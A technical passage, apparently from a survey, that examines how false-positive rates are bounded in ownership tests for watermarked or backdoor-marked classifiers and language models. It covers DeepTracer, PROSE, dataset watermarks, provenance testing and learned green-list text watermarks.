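The largest relative gap is for MNIST at the stricter level, with 5 false alarms (0.014 percent of the trials) against a prediction of about 10. A count that low would occur by chance about one time in twenty, which is unremarkable among eight comparisons.

Classifiers are often strongly biased toward certain classes on inputs as odd as these triggers, but Poursiami and colleagues point out that this bias does not affect the match probability of 1/K, because the labels are random. The trials could have exposed a faulty program, such as one that drew some labels more often than others, but they could not have refuted the theorem.

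The bound holds whether or not the mark was embedded successfully. Marked models averaged between 47.7 and 50 matches in two of the three types of hyperdimensional classifier. The simplest type, which learns in a single pass over the data, averaged between 3 and 7.7 matches, close to chance, so the test did not detect its mark.

### A chance rate that nobody built in

Many papers use the same binomial formula without the random draw that justifies it. Adi and colleagues used it both with and without the draw. Their theory assumes that when an input has no right answer, a model gives each of the K labels with probability 1/K over the randomness in training. This assumption about model behavior could easily be false, since a developer who trained a classifier ten times might get "horse" for the same noise picture nearly every time.

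In their experiment, however, Adi and colleagues drew a random label for each of 100 abstract images, which makes the average match rate 1/K without any such claim. Their unmarked classifiers matched 7 percent of the labels with ten classes and 1 percent with a hundred. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes other schemes of that period that gave one fixed label to every picture with a certain logo or noise pattern, so the 1/K rate had to be assumed for them.

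*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still relies on it. Yang and colleagues wanted a mark that survives when someone trains a new classifier on the marked one's answers, so they built their triggers from ordinary pictures. For a ten-class dataset of animals and vehicles, each trigger is a collage of an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and the marked model is trained to label these collages "frog". They chose "frog" because an unmarked classifier gave it the lowest probability. They then kept 2,000 collages that both the marked model and a trial copy of it labelled "frog" but the unmarked classifier did not. The test flags a suspect model that labels at least 20 percent of them "frog".

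In an appendix, Yang and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate as if an unmarked model labelled each collage "frog" independently with probability one in ten. The probability of 400 or more such answers out of 2,000 is then below 10⁻³⁸. But neither the label nor the collages were chosen at random, so there is no randomness to average over. The 2,000 collages also share one label. An unmarked model that labels a quarter of such collages "frog" would be wrongly flagged every time. Even if that label had been chosen at random, a model with a strong preference for one label would still have a false-positive rate of at least 10 percent.

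Yang and colleagues' own measurements contradict the assumption. If it were true, the share of collages that an unmarked model labels "frog" would nearly always be between 8 and 12 percent. For the models they trained without this mark, using varied data and methods, the share ranged from 0.04 to 7.64 percent.

Here the error favours the accused because Yang and colleagues picked an unlikely label, but it can also work against the accused. They also tested an older scheme that assigns a single label to a set of unrelated images. An unmarked classifier predicted that label for 18.56 percent of the images on the animals and vehicles dataset, and another predicted it for 1.10 percent on the clothing dataset. Both datasets have ten classes, so the binomial formula assumes a match rate of 10 percent. With 2,000 triggers and a match rate of 18.56 percent, the formula would give an unmarked model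 a p-value below 10⁻²⁸.

Bouaziz and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier dataset watermarks. The p-values for those watermarks assume that a trigger will not shift an unmarked model's confidence by more than a set amount, but nobody had proved this or justified the amount.

DeepTracer would have a guaranteed bound on false positives if it assigned separate random labels to many different combinations of animals and vehicles, though a mark split up this way might not survive copying as well. Its 20 percent threshold currently rests on the fact that none of the models trained without the mark reached 8 percent. How well this result applies to a stranger's model depends on how closely that model resembles the ones tested.

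## What if the threshold is set from a sample of unmarked models?

DeepTracer's 20 percent threshold is based on experience with unmarked models rather than on a random draw, and the same is true for many other marks. Some use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. Others use a habit of style as the mark, or get the score from a detector that is itself a neural network. Nobody can calculate how often an unmarked model will score highly on such a test, so the tester runs the test on some unmarked models and sets the threshold above their scores.

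This approach rests on the premise, stated in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2021), that marked and unmarked models behave in statistically different ways. An experiment can confirm this for the unmarked models in a laboratory, but the judge needs to know whether it also holds for the model in dispute.

### Early thresholds for image classifiers

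In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven marks for image classifiers and found that the original papers gave no method for setting a threshold. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues could have derived a threshold for Adi and colleagues' mark, because its labels are random, but they saw no way to derive one for Blackmarks, a scheme built on adversarial examples. An adversarial example made for one model often fools other models too, and it is hard to predict how often.

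Lukas and colleagues therefore measured the thresholds. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys and tried every key on 30 unmarked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal curve to the share of the key that each model matched and set the threshold so that 5 percent of the curve lay above it.

The thresholds differed greatly between schemes and datasets. For Blackmarks, a suspect model had to match 62 percent of the key on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on ImageNet. Another scheme, which adds noise to pictures of one class and gives them all the label of another, had thresholds of 49 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on ImageNet. An owner who used one dataset's threshold on another could set it far too high or far too low.

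Adi and colleagues' watermark can be used to check the method. With 100 triggers and ten classes, a normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives a threshold of 14.9 percent, close to the 15.0 percent that Lukas and colleagues measured. On ImageNet they measured a threshold of 0.66 percent, so a single match in 100 triggers is enough to exceed it. An unmarked model that matches each trigger with probability one in 1,000 will have at least one match 9.5 percent of the time. This is nearly double the intended false-positive rate, because the normal approximation is poor when matches are so rare.

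Training time was another difficulty. On a single graphics processor, one classifier took about an hour to train for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues used ready-made public models for ImageNet. They concede that the need for many unmarked models limits the method's usefulness.

### How many unmarked models are enough?

Suppose a tester tries n unmarked models and the test flags none of them. If the false-positive rate is p, and the models are independent draws from the population that future suspects will come from, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean result very unlikely. Setting the probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

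p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74, so the bound is 26 percent. A test that flags none of ten unmarked models could still flag about one in four other unmarked models.

| Unmarked models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, so bounding the rate at one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 clean results. Lukas and colleagues put the price of training one ImageNet classifier at $43. At that price, training 3,000 classifiers would cost $129,000 and training 300,000 would cost about $13 million.

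The bound also holds if the tester sets the threshold at the highest of the n scores and flags only models that score above it. It fails if the tester used the same models to choose the questions or train the detector, because doing so may have lowered those models' scores.

### Why more questions do not replace more models

Every unmarked model has its own rate of accidental matches. Asking one model more questions measures its rate more precisely but doesn't show how the rate varies from model to model. Testers are tempted to count answers instead of models because asking a model 1,000 questions is much cheaper than training 1,000 models.

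If one unmarked model in four happens to write in the marked style, the probability that none of three reference models does is 0.75³, or 42 percent. In that case, asking each model 1,000 questions will produce 3,000 answers without a match. A tester who sets n to 3,000, the number of answers, will report a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, although the true rate is 25 percent. Setting n to 3, the number of models, gives an upper bound of 63 percent.

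Lukas and colleagues had 3,000 scores for each scheme on CIFAR-10, one for every pairing of 100 keys with 30 models. They treated keys and models as independent random draws, but the scores contain information about only 30 models.

### PROSE and its threshold of 22 answers

A watermark called PROSE shows how this problem can go unnoticed in a careful calculation. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to end its answers to school mathematics questions with a sentence whose structure fits one of four private templates. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" each fit a template. The tester asks the suspect model 100 questions, and an automatic checker counts the answers whose last sentence fits a template. The marked models produced between 96 and 100 matches.

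Sun, Chen and colleagues derive the threshold in four steps:

1. They put 100 questions to each of three unmarked models: two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.2. None of the 300 answers matched.
2. They apply the zero-failures bound to each model separately, with n as the number of answers. The highest plausible rate of accidental matches is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 percent per answer. They do not pool the 300 answers, because that would assume that the three models share one rate.
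3. At this rate an unmarked model gives 2.95 matches in 100 answers on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to exceed its average. Here the probability of exceeding it by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/100), which equals 0.001 when t is 18.6.
4. The sum of 2.95 and 18.6 is 21.5, which they round up to 22.

The appendix counts a model as marked at 22 matches, while the main text requires more than 22. Putting 22 into the inequality gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.0007.

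The calculation assumes that a given model's answers to different questions are approximately independent, which is reasonable for questions asked in separate conversations. The threshold also leaves some room for dependence, because if the answers were exactly independent, the binomial distribution would allow a threshold of only ten.

The figure of 2.95 percent is the weaker part of the calculation, because it describes three models but is applied to every unmarked model. PROSE's templates are natural ways to end a solution, chosen so that readers won't notice them. A developer who has never seen the marked model could train a tutoring model to end each solution with "After adding the amounts, the total comes to" and the number. That model might match in 60 answers out of 100. Even if its answers were independent, the test would wrongly flag it as marked almost every time. As a sample of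 unmarked models, the experiment has n = 3, which gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the false positive rate.

Sun, Chen and colleagues report no false positives, but they checked this on the same three models they used to set the threshold. Those models produced no matches, so they were certain to fall below it. An owner could raise the threshold to 50 and still detect all the unaltered marked models. This would avoid flagging an unmarked model with a mild version of the habit, but three reference models are too few to establish how common the strong version is.

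### A detector trained on its own reference models

A test for robot controllers also uses a sample of queries in place of a sample of models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the owner trains such a model on images that contain a hidden message. To test a suspect model, the tester replaces two of its components, one of them with a classifier that outputs the probability that the model carries the mark. The test score is the average of many such probabilities. The tester therefore needs access to the suspect's internal modules, which is more than black-box or grey-box access provides.

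The threshold comes from two unmarked reference models, one trained on ordinary images and one on images with random messages. The tester pools their individual probabilities and takes a high quantile, for example the value that 99 percent of them fall below. With N pooled values, a standard inequality says that the true share of values above the threshold exceeds the intended share by at most

√( ln(2/β) / 2N ),

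with confidence 1 − β. For 10,000 values and 95 percent confidence this is 1.4 percentage points. Sun, Wang and colleagues would conclude that an unmarked model exceeds the threshold at most 2.4 percent of the time.

But N is the number of queries, and there are only two models. The inequality also requires independent values, and in the experiments each run of the robot produces ten values. Finally, the quantile describes single probabilities, while the verdict depends on an average.

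The owner also trains the detector on the same two reference models, specifically to give them probabilities near zero, so their low scores are poor evidence about a model the detector was not trained on. In one experiment, Sun, Wang and colleagues used a simpler detector that replaces only the final component. It gave the reference model with random messages an average probability of 0.02 percent, but gave another unmarked model, an official public release, 98 percent. Any threshold based on values near zero would have led to a false accusation.

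The full detector gave that public model 0.01 percent. In eight tests covering two types of controller and four sets of tasks, the highest average for an official unmarked model was 0.6 percent. These eight results are more informative than any number of further queries to the two reference models. But even if all eight are independent, the zero-failures bound on the false positive rate is 31 percent.

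### The paired t-test

Another common procedure compares each input with its own marked version. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to protect published datasets. The owner adds a pattern, such as a small cross, to a tenth of the images and changes their labels to one target class. A classifier trained on the dataset learns to assign that class to any image with the pattern.

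The test needs grey-box access. The tester takes m images from other classes, adds the cross to a copy of each, and records how much the suspect's probability for the target class rises. If the average rise is d and the standard deviation of the rises is s, the test statistic is

t = (d − τ) / (s / √m).

The margin τ is the largest rise that the tester is willing to attribute to other causes. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.2 and m to 100. With these values, if the average rise is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, t is 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.0006.

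In the image experiments, classifiers trained on the marked data had average rises between 0.72 and 0.99, and p-values between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁸¹. Unmarked classifiers had rises close to zero and p-values of about 1. When the tester sees only labels, Li and colleagues use a rank test on the predicted class numbers. This test is less sensitive, with p-values as high as 0.018 for models trained on marked ImageNet data. Because it uses the class numbers, Li and colleagues recommend a target class near the middle of the numbering.

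The t-test's p-value accounts for how much the average rise would vary between different samples of 100 images. A rejection is therefore evidence that, for the one model tested, the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 0.2 on average over all such images. Li and colleagues go further and treat the rejection as proof that the model was trained on the marked data.

An owner might mark animal pictures with a blue strip along the bottom and choose "fish" as the target class. Many unmarked classifiers associate blue with water, and one of them might raise its probability for "fish" by 0.3 whenever the strip appears. The null hypothesis of the t-test is then false, although the model is unmarked. The test will probably flag the model with 100 images and almost certainly with 10,000.

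Li and colleagues also prove a condition under which the test will detect a mark. With m = 100, a significance level of 0.05 and an initial probability for the target class below 5 percent, the test will detect the mark if the pattern succeeds on about a third of the images. It will therefore also flag an unmarked model on which the pattern happens to succeed that often.

The margin protects against false positives if natural rises stay below it. The t-test can't establish whether they do, because it uses no data on the population of unmarked models. In most of Li and colleagues' experiments the natural rise was 0.01 or less, but for one unmarked model that classifies networks of scientific collaborators, it was about 0.1, half the margin.

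### Unrelated models as the baseline

All the procedures so far fix a threshold before the tester examines the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025, NeurIPS) describes a test in which the comparison depends on the suspect. The test needs no watermark because it relies on the fact that fine-tuned models tend to keep answering like their parents.

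The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and a set of control models, which are comparable models that are certainly not ancestors of the suspect. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which the first tokens of their replies match. A fixed similarity threshold would not work, since two of the pre-trained models in the study agreed on 64 percent of 1,000 prompts.

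For each control, the tester uses a two-proportion z-test to check whether the suspect agrees more often with the supposed parent than with that control. The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only if its agreement with the parent is significantly higher in every comparison. Nikolić and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten controls and α = 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

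This is stricter than the rule requires, because the parent has to win every comparison. If some control is truly at least as similar to the suspect as the parent is, the parent will win that comparison at most 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, as it did for the choice of images in the t-test. It does not limit how often an unrelated model will truly resemble the supposed parent more than it resembles any control.

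Nikolić and colleagues measured this on public models. The more varied of their two benchmarks has 57 pre-trained models, which also serve as the controls, and 383 models derived from them. The tester did not know the parent and had to name the most similar candidate.

| Prompts per model | Share of accusations that were correct | Share of derived models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 56% |
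| 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts increased the test's power but made its accusations less reliable. Nikolić and colleagues explain that a few prompts reveal only strong similarities, which usually come from derivation, while more prompts also reveal weak ones, which may come from similar training data. When the tester suspected one particular parent model, nearly all accusations were correct.

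The choice of controls mattered far more than the number of prompts. With only four controls, drawn at random from the 57, fewer than 10 percent of accusations were correct. On the other benchmark, where all ten pre-trained models are general-purpose, 55 percent were correct with four random controls. A test of a programming model needs other programming models among its controls, because otherwise ordinary programming habits look like inheritance. Nikolić and colleagues say they can only measure the errors from badly chosen controls, not derive a bound on them.

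### When reference models stop resembling the suspect

The zero-failures bound assumes that the suspect comes from the same population as the reference models. A change in training practice can break this assumption. Lukas and colleagues give the example of Frontier Stitching, a scheme whose key consists of adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ordinary classifiers get many of these images wrong, while the marked model has learned to get them right. But adversarial training, which developers use to defend against attacks, also teaches a model to classify such images correctly. It therefore raises an independently trained model's score on the owner's key, and a threshold based on ordinary classifiers could wrongly identify that model as stolen.

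Age has a similar effect. Lukas and colleagues used 20 reference models for ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to MobileNetV2, with designs from the 2010s. PROSE's three reference models date from 2024. An owner may test a suspect model years after setting the threshold, when developers have changed how models are built and how the models phrase their answers.

A large collection of reference models may also contain fewer independent models than its size suggests. If a tester ran a style test on the 57 pre-trained and 383 derived models in Nikolić and colleagues' varied benchmark and flagged none, the formula with n = 440 would give a bound of 0.7 percent on the false positive rate. But the derived models may have inherited their style from the pre-trained ones. Counting only the pre-trained models gives n = 57 and a bound of 5 percent, and even 57 may be too many because those models may share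 training data.

Finally, owners usually test a model because it already behaves like their own. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can be very alike, so this resemblance may not come from copying. The most informative reference models are therefore unmarked ones that do the same job as the suspect, date from the same period and resemble the owner's model about as closely. There may be only a few. If a judge finds ten and the test flags none of them, a false-positive rate of 26 percent is still possible. A key with randomly drawn answers avoids the problem, because its bound on the false-positive rate does not depend on which unmarked models exist.

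## How is a mark learned from watermarked text tested?

Unlike a habit of style, a watermark's green list is drawn at random, so a tester can calculate a p-value for a suspect model without collecting reference models. Sander and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2024. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is deciding which tokens to count.

### The score and its null distribution

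The tester collects N tokens from the suspect and treats each one, together with the two tokens before it, as a triple. The score S is the number of triples whose third token is on the green list for the first two. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the distributional null is

S ~ Binomial(N, γ),

and the p-value comes from the same kind of binomial sum as in DyePack.

With a large N, the test can detect a very small excess of green tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a significance level of one in 100,000, a passage of 200 tokens needs 78 green ones, or 39 percent. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens in one of their tests, where about 57,130 green tokens, or 25.4 percent, are enough. A student model that has learned only a trace of the mark can reach this share. But a small flaw in the test that raises the green share from 25 to 25.4 percent would also lead to a false accusation here,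 though it would hardly matter for a single short passage.

### Repeated tokens and copied tokens

The binomial distribution is right if every triple has its own independent chance γ of being green. Sander and colleagues prove that this holds for an unmarked suspect under two conditions, assuming that the green lists for different pairs are unrelated:

1. The tester counts no triple more than once.
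2. No counted triple already appears in the context, meaning the text that the suspect had received before it produced the token.

The first condition rules out cases like the model that only repeats "ha", but much less repetition can cause a false positive in a large test. Suppose an unmarked model ends each of 1,000 answers with "Hope this helps", and treat each word as one token. The tester counts 100,000 tokens, so the expected number of green tokens is 25,000, with a standard deviation of 137. For one key in four, "helps" is green after "Hope this". With such a key, all 1,000 repetitions are green, which is 750 more than the average over keys. The total is then about 25,750, which has a p-value of about two in 100 million. The test would therefore wrongly flag this model for about a quarter of all keys. If the tester counts "Hope this helps" only once, it adds at most one green token.

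The second condition deals with copying. Suppose the marked model wrote the question "How can a small garden save water in a dry summer?" and 60 percent of the tokens in its questions are green. An unmarked suspect begins its answer with "A small garden can save water in a dry summer by". This answer copies four triples from the question: "save water in", "water in a", "in a dry" and "a dry summer". If the suspect copies four triples from each of 10,000 questions, the tester counts 40,000 copied tokens, and about 24,000 of them are green instead of 10,000. Counting each triple once barely reduces this excess, because different questions mostly contain different triples.

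In practice, Sander and colleagues use a stricter rule than the second condition requires. They skip every token whose preceding pair occurs in the question, whatever token comes next. This rule raised the average p-value for an unmarked student to 0.42.

That average is still a little below the expected 0.5, and Sander and colleagues suspect some remaining dependence between shorter sequences of tokens. The gap could also be chance, since the p-values had a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives the average of ten a standard error of about 0.09. So few runs cannot show whether the p-values are accurate near one in 100,000, so the tester has to rely on the proof for that.

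### Testing with text alone

With black-box access, the tester needs the suspect to write text in which the mark is likely to show. Sander and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They put about 10,000 questions written by the marked model to the suspect, and get about 1.5 million tokens in reply.
2. They keep only the tokens whose preceding pair is on a list of pairs that occur in the marked model's outputs.
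3. They remove repeated triples and tokens whose preceding pair occurs in the question. After this and the previous step, about 600,000 tokens remain.
4. They count the green tokens and calculate the binomial p-value.

The second step removes tokens that follow pairs probably absent from the student's training data, since these tokens would only add noise. If the owner has kept the text generated for the suspect's holder, the list of pairs to keep comes from that text. Otherwise, it comes from 100,000 new instructions that the marked model generates. Because the filter ignores the token that follows each pair, it doesn't favour green tokens in an unmarked model. In one experiment, 75,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it.

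### Reading mode

A tester who can see the suspect model's next-token predictions for any text does not need text generated by the suspect. The tester can instead feed text generated by the marked model to the suspect and record the token it predicts as most probable at each position. Sander and colleagues call this reading mode.

Suppose the text contains "after heavy rain". The tester gives the suspect the text up to "after heavy" and takes its top prediction for the next token, which might be "rain", "snow" or "traffic". The tester checks whether this prediction is on the green list for "after heavy". The real next token, "rain", isn't scored, but the tester gives it to the suspect before the next prediction. The suspect therefore always predicts from a context in which the marked model once chose a token. If it wrote its own answers instead, it would soon drift into other wording, where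 it may have learned nothing about the green lists.

Copying can distort this test too. Sander and colleagues give the example of a text that contains "The weather is nice" twice. When the suspect reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just received that sentence. They therefore skip a prediction if the preceding pair of tokens has already occurred in the suspect's context. For an unmarked student, the average p-value was 0.053 without this rule and 0.46 with it.

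### What the first experiments found

Sander and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They generated the data with and without the watermark and mixed the two in six proportions, with between 0 and 100 percent of the data watermarked. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on each mixture for three passes. Llama-1 had been trained on different data than Llama-2-chat, which made it less likely that a shared origin would affect the results.

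| Access | Owner kept the text generated for the suspect's holder | Owner did not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mode | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data, below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% |
| Text only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ only with 10% or more |

Reading mode did better although it scored fewer tokens, 225,000 against 600,000. The gap matters most in the right-hand column, the more realistic case.

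Each of these p-values is an average, so a single test can give a weaker result. Sander and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the p-values from about ten batches of text. In one reading-mode experiment with 5 percent marked data, the student had trained on only 0.1 percent of the text that the owner had kept. The average p-value was 10⁻⁵·⁸, and the exponent had a standard deviation of 1.8. If the exponents were roughly normally distributed, about a third of such tests would miss a threshold of 10⁻⁵. The experiment also had only one student for each mixture, so it does not show how much the result varies between students.

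An owner may not know the subject or language of the text that the suspect model learned from. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on marked English text and prompted it with the beginnings of Wikipedia articles in five languages. The p-values for the five languages ranged from below 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 10⁻². The owner can run all five tests and combine their p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over m independent tests and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The combined p-value was also below 10⁻⁵⁰. To keep the tests independent, each triple should be counted in only one of them.

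A learned watermark is also harder to detect when its green list depends on more preceding tokens. When the list depended on one preceding token, a text-only test with 30,000 scored tokens gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a student trained entirely on marked text. The average was 10⁻¹⁰ with two preceding tokens and about 0.04 with four. There are more possible long contexts than short ones, so each occurs less often in the training data and the student has fewer chances to learn its green list.

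### Marked text chosen for its green tokens

In reading mode, the suspect receives text full of green tokens, but with an ordinary green list this does not make an unmarked model predict green tokens too often. The marked model has already written "after heavy" when the program works out the green list for that pair. If the pair is new, its list has not influenced anything the suspect has received so far, so an unmarked suspect's prediction is green with probability γ.

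The argument fails if someone chooses among finished passages. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a scheme called WaterMax. The model writes several short drafts without any bias, the program keeps the draft with the most green tokens, and the model continues from it. A draft with "after heavy rain" is more likely to be kept if "rain" is green, so the green list for "after heavy" affects whether "after heavy" appears in the text. Since many language models would also predict "rain" there, an unmarked suspect given the kept text will predict green tokens too often.

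Fernandez and colleagues confirmed this on about 100,000 marked tokens, which they produced by having a model reword 300 excerpts from Dickens. For an unmarked suspect, the reading test gave a p-value of 0.93 when the mark was an ordinary green list and 10⁻⁶ when it was WaterMax.

Removing duplicates does not correct this bias. Fernandez and colleagues count each preceding pair only once in the whole test, which they say fully removes the problem of copying, but the selection has already affected the first occurrence of a pair, which is the one the tester keeps. Comparing the true key with unused keys would not help either, since only the true key influenced the choice of text. A text-only test with unmarked prompts avoids the bias, because nothing that an unmarked suspect receives depends on the key.

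Beam search is a less clear case because it keeps several candidate continuations and drops those that later turn out less probable, so later green tokens can affect which earlier words are kept. Fernandez and colleagues found a p-value of 0.76 for a green list applied with beam search, which gives no sign of bias. However, a test on 100,000 tokens could easily miss a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the green share, which would matter in a test on several million tokens. An owner could also create the WaterMax problem by hand, for example by having a document reworded ten times and publishing the version with the most green tokens.

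### Controlling both kinds of error

The binomial calculation limits false positives, but only experiments show how often the test misses a real mark. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (Cai, Li and Zhang, 2025) treats both errors mathematically, using the independence null. In its setting, the owner gives the keys to a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, which tests the suspect's text.

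The chance of missing a mark depends on how much of it the suspect model has inherited. Under complete inheritance, the suspect follows the same rule as the marked model. Under partial inheritance, its token probabilities may differ from the marked model's by a total variation distance of at most 1 − θ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. In Cai and colleagues' version of the green list, the marked model picks only green tokens, so a suspect with partial inheritance picks a green token with probability at least θ.

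They derive two thresholds for the number of green tokens. The first keeps the false-positive rate at a chosen α:

Nγ + z × √(Nγ(1 − γ)),

where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The second makes the sum of the two error rates as small as possible in the worst case, when N is large:

N × ln[(1 − γ)/(1 − θ)] / ln[θ(1 − γ)/(γ(1 − θ))], rounded up.

With 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, the first threshold is 112 green tokens, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5 percent and misses almost no suspect that has inherited this much of the mark. The second is 133, which would wrongly flag about two in a million unmarked suspects and miss about three in a million marked ones. Cai and colleagues prove that, as the text gets longer, no other test does better in the worst case.

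The guarantee about missed marks depends on the assumed θ, which the tester does not know. A student with a faint trace of the mark may be far below 0.8. With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.05, a test needs about 480 tokens for 80 percent power if 30 percent of the suspect's tokens are green, and about 11,700 if only 26 percent are. Cai and colleagues concede that partial inheritance may not fully describe real models, but argue that a rough value of θ is enough. For the green list, a wrong value does not affect the first threshold, which does not contain θ, but it can shift the second. Their theory also assumes that every position has a fresh key, so the tester must still remove repeated triples.

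Cai and colleagues' experiment with real models used a different watermark, Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, whereas in unmarked text the values are spread evenly. Cai and colleagues had the model OPT-1.3B write 1,500 marked sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. They then took 1,000 tokens each from the original and the fine-tuned GPT-2. Over 100 repetitions, the false-positive rate stayed near 5 percent, and their scoring rule missed fewer marks than two older ones. With 100 repetitions, a true rate of 5 percent could easily show up as anything from 1 to 9 percent.

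Cai and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised case without a watermark, the suspect's text alone cannot reveal whether it was trained on another model's outputs. The proof assumes that an innocent suspect's training data have the same distribution as those outputs and that the amount of data grows without limit. Innocent and guilty suspects then produce text with the same distribution, so the two error rates of any test add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Real training data seldom match another model's outputs this closely, so the result does not rule out every test without a watermark.

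### Marked benchmarks

The owner of a benchmark knows exactly which text a suspect model may have trained on. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B reword the questions of three benchmarks, using a green list that covered half the vocabulary and a different key for each benchmark. In one reworded question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73 percent of the tokens are green. Three Llama models ranked in the same order on the original and reworded versions of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, even when 80 percent of the tokens in the reworded version were green.

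The tester then runs reading mode on the published questions. This test requires the suspect model's predictions, whereas DyePack's triggers require only its answers. The model's holder could compute the predictions without releasing the parameters, but a judge would then have to trust the holder's calculation.

To try the test on pre-training instead of fine-tuning, Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During training they inserted batches containing the three benchmarks, about 500,000 tokens in total, a varying number of times. The p-value was below 0.001 when this had inflated a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 percent, and near 0.5 for models that had not seen the benchmarks. An owner who can generate new marked text can strengthen a weak result by scoring more of it, but someone testing with a benchmark is limited to its fixed number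 of questions.

The benchmark study describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the questions. This is the common misreading shown in the twenty-question example.

### Marks designed for a student to learn

An ordinary green list raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that a student would hardly ever produce. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to spend the distortion where a student will learn most from it. The owner doesn't know which model a rival will train, so a small stand-in, the proxy, takes its place. While the teacher writes, the program adds to each token's score a multiple of

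Δ = q × (1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −q × L for any other token,

where q is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "sum" 0.1 and "subtract" 0.3, and only the first two are green. Then L is 0.7, and the three values are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. The plain green list would raise "add" and "sum" equally. The formula comes from an approximate calculation of how training on a token would change the proxy's total probability for green tokens.

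Xu and colleagues also change the test. Reading mode as described above records only the top prediction, so it misses a green token whose probability rises from 10 to 12 percent without becoming the favourite. They instead add up the suspect's probabilities for all green tokens after each of n contexts, and average these sums. If the average is g, the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

If the suspect is unmarked, each sum is the probability that a fixed distribution gives to a randomly drawn fraction γ of the vocabulary, so its average over the possible keys is γ. If no two contexts end in the same pair of tokens, the green lists are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the formula. With black-box access, the tester asks the suspect for one token after each context and uses the fraction of these tokens that are green. The tester can therefore apply a form of reading mode to any service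 that will continue a supplied text, using one query per context.

The formula is conservative. With 10,000 contexts, γ = 0.5 and a green share of 52 percent, it gives a p-value of 0.0003, while the binomial calculation for single sampled tokens gives about 0.00003. However, the proof has a gap because it treats the contexts as fixed, although in the experiments the marked teacher wrote them with the key. If the last two tokens of a context occurred earlier in the same context, an unmarked suspect may copy a green token from it, so a tester should also skip such contexts.

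In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher solved school mathematics problems, and 3-billion-parameter students trained on its solutions. At the same teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.09 with the plain green list and 0.01 with the new method. Xu and colleagues present this as an improvement of nearly a factor of ten, but the plain green list would need only about 1.9 times as many contexts to reach 0.01. This is because doubling the number of contexts squares the p-value if the excess stays the same. The new method also has a drawback at high strength, though at the settings they chose for comparison, the teacher answered 52 percent of the problems correctly with it and 47 percent with the green list.

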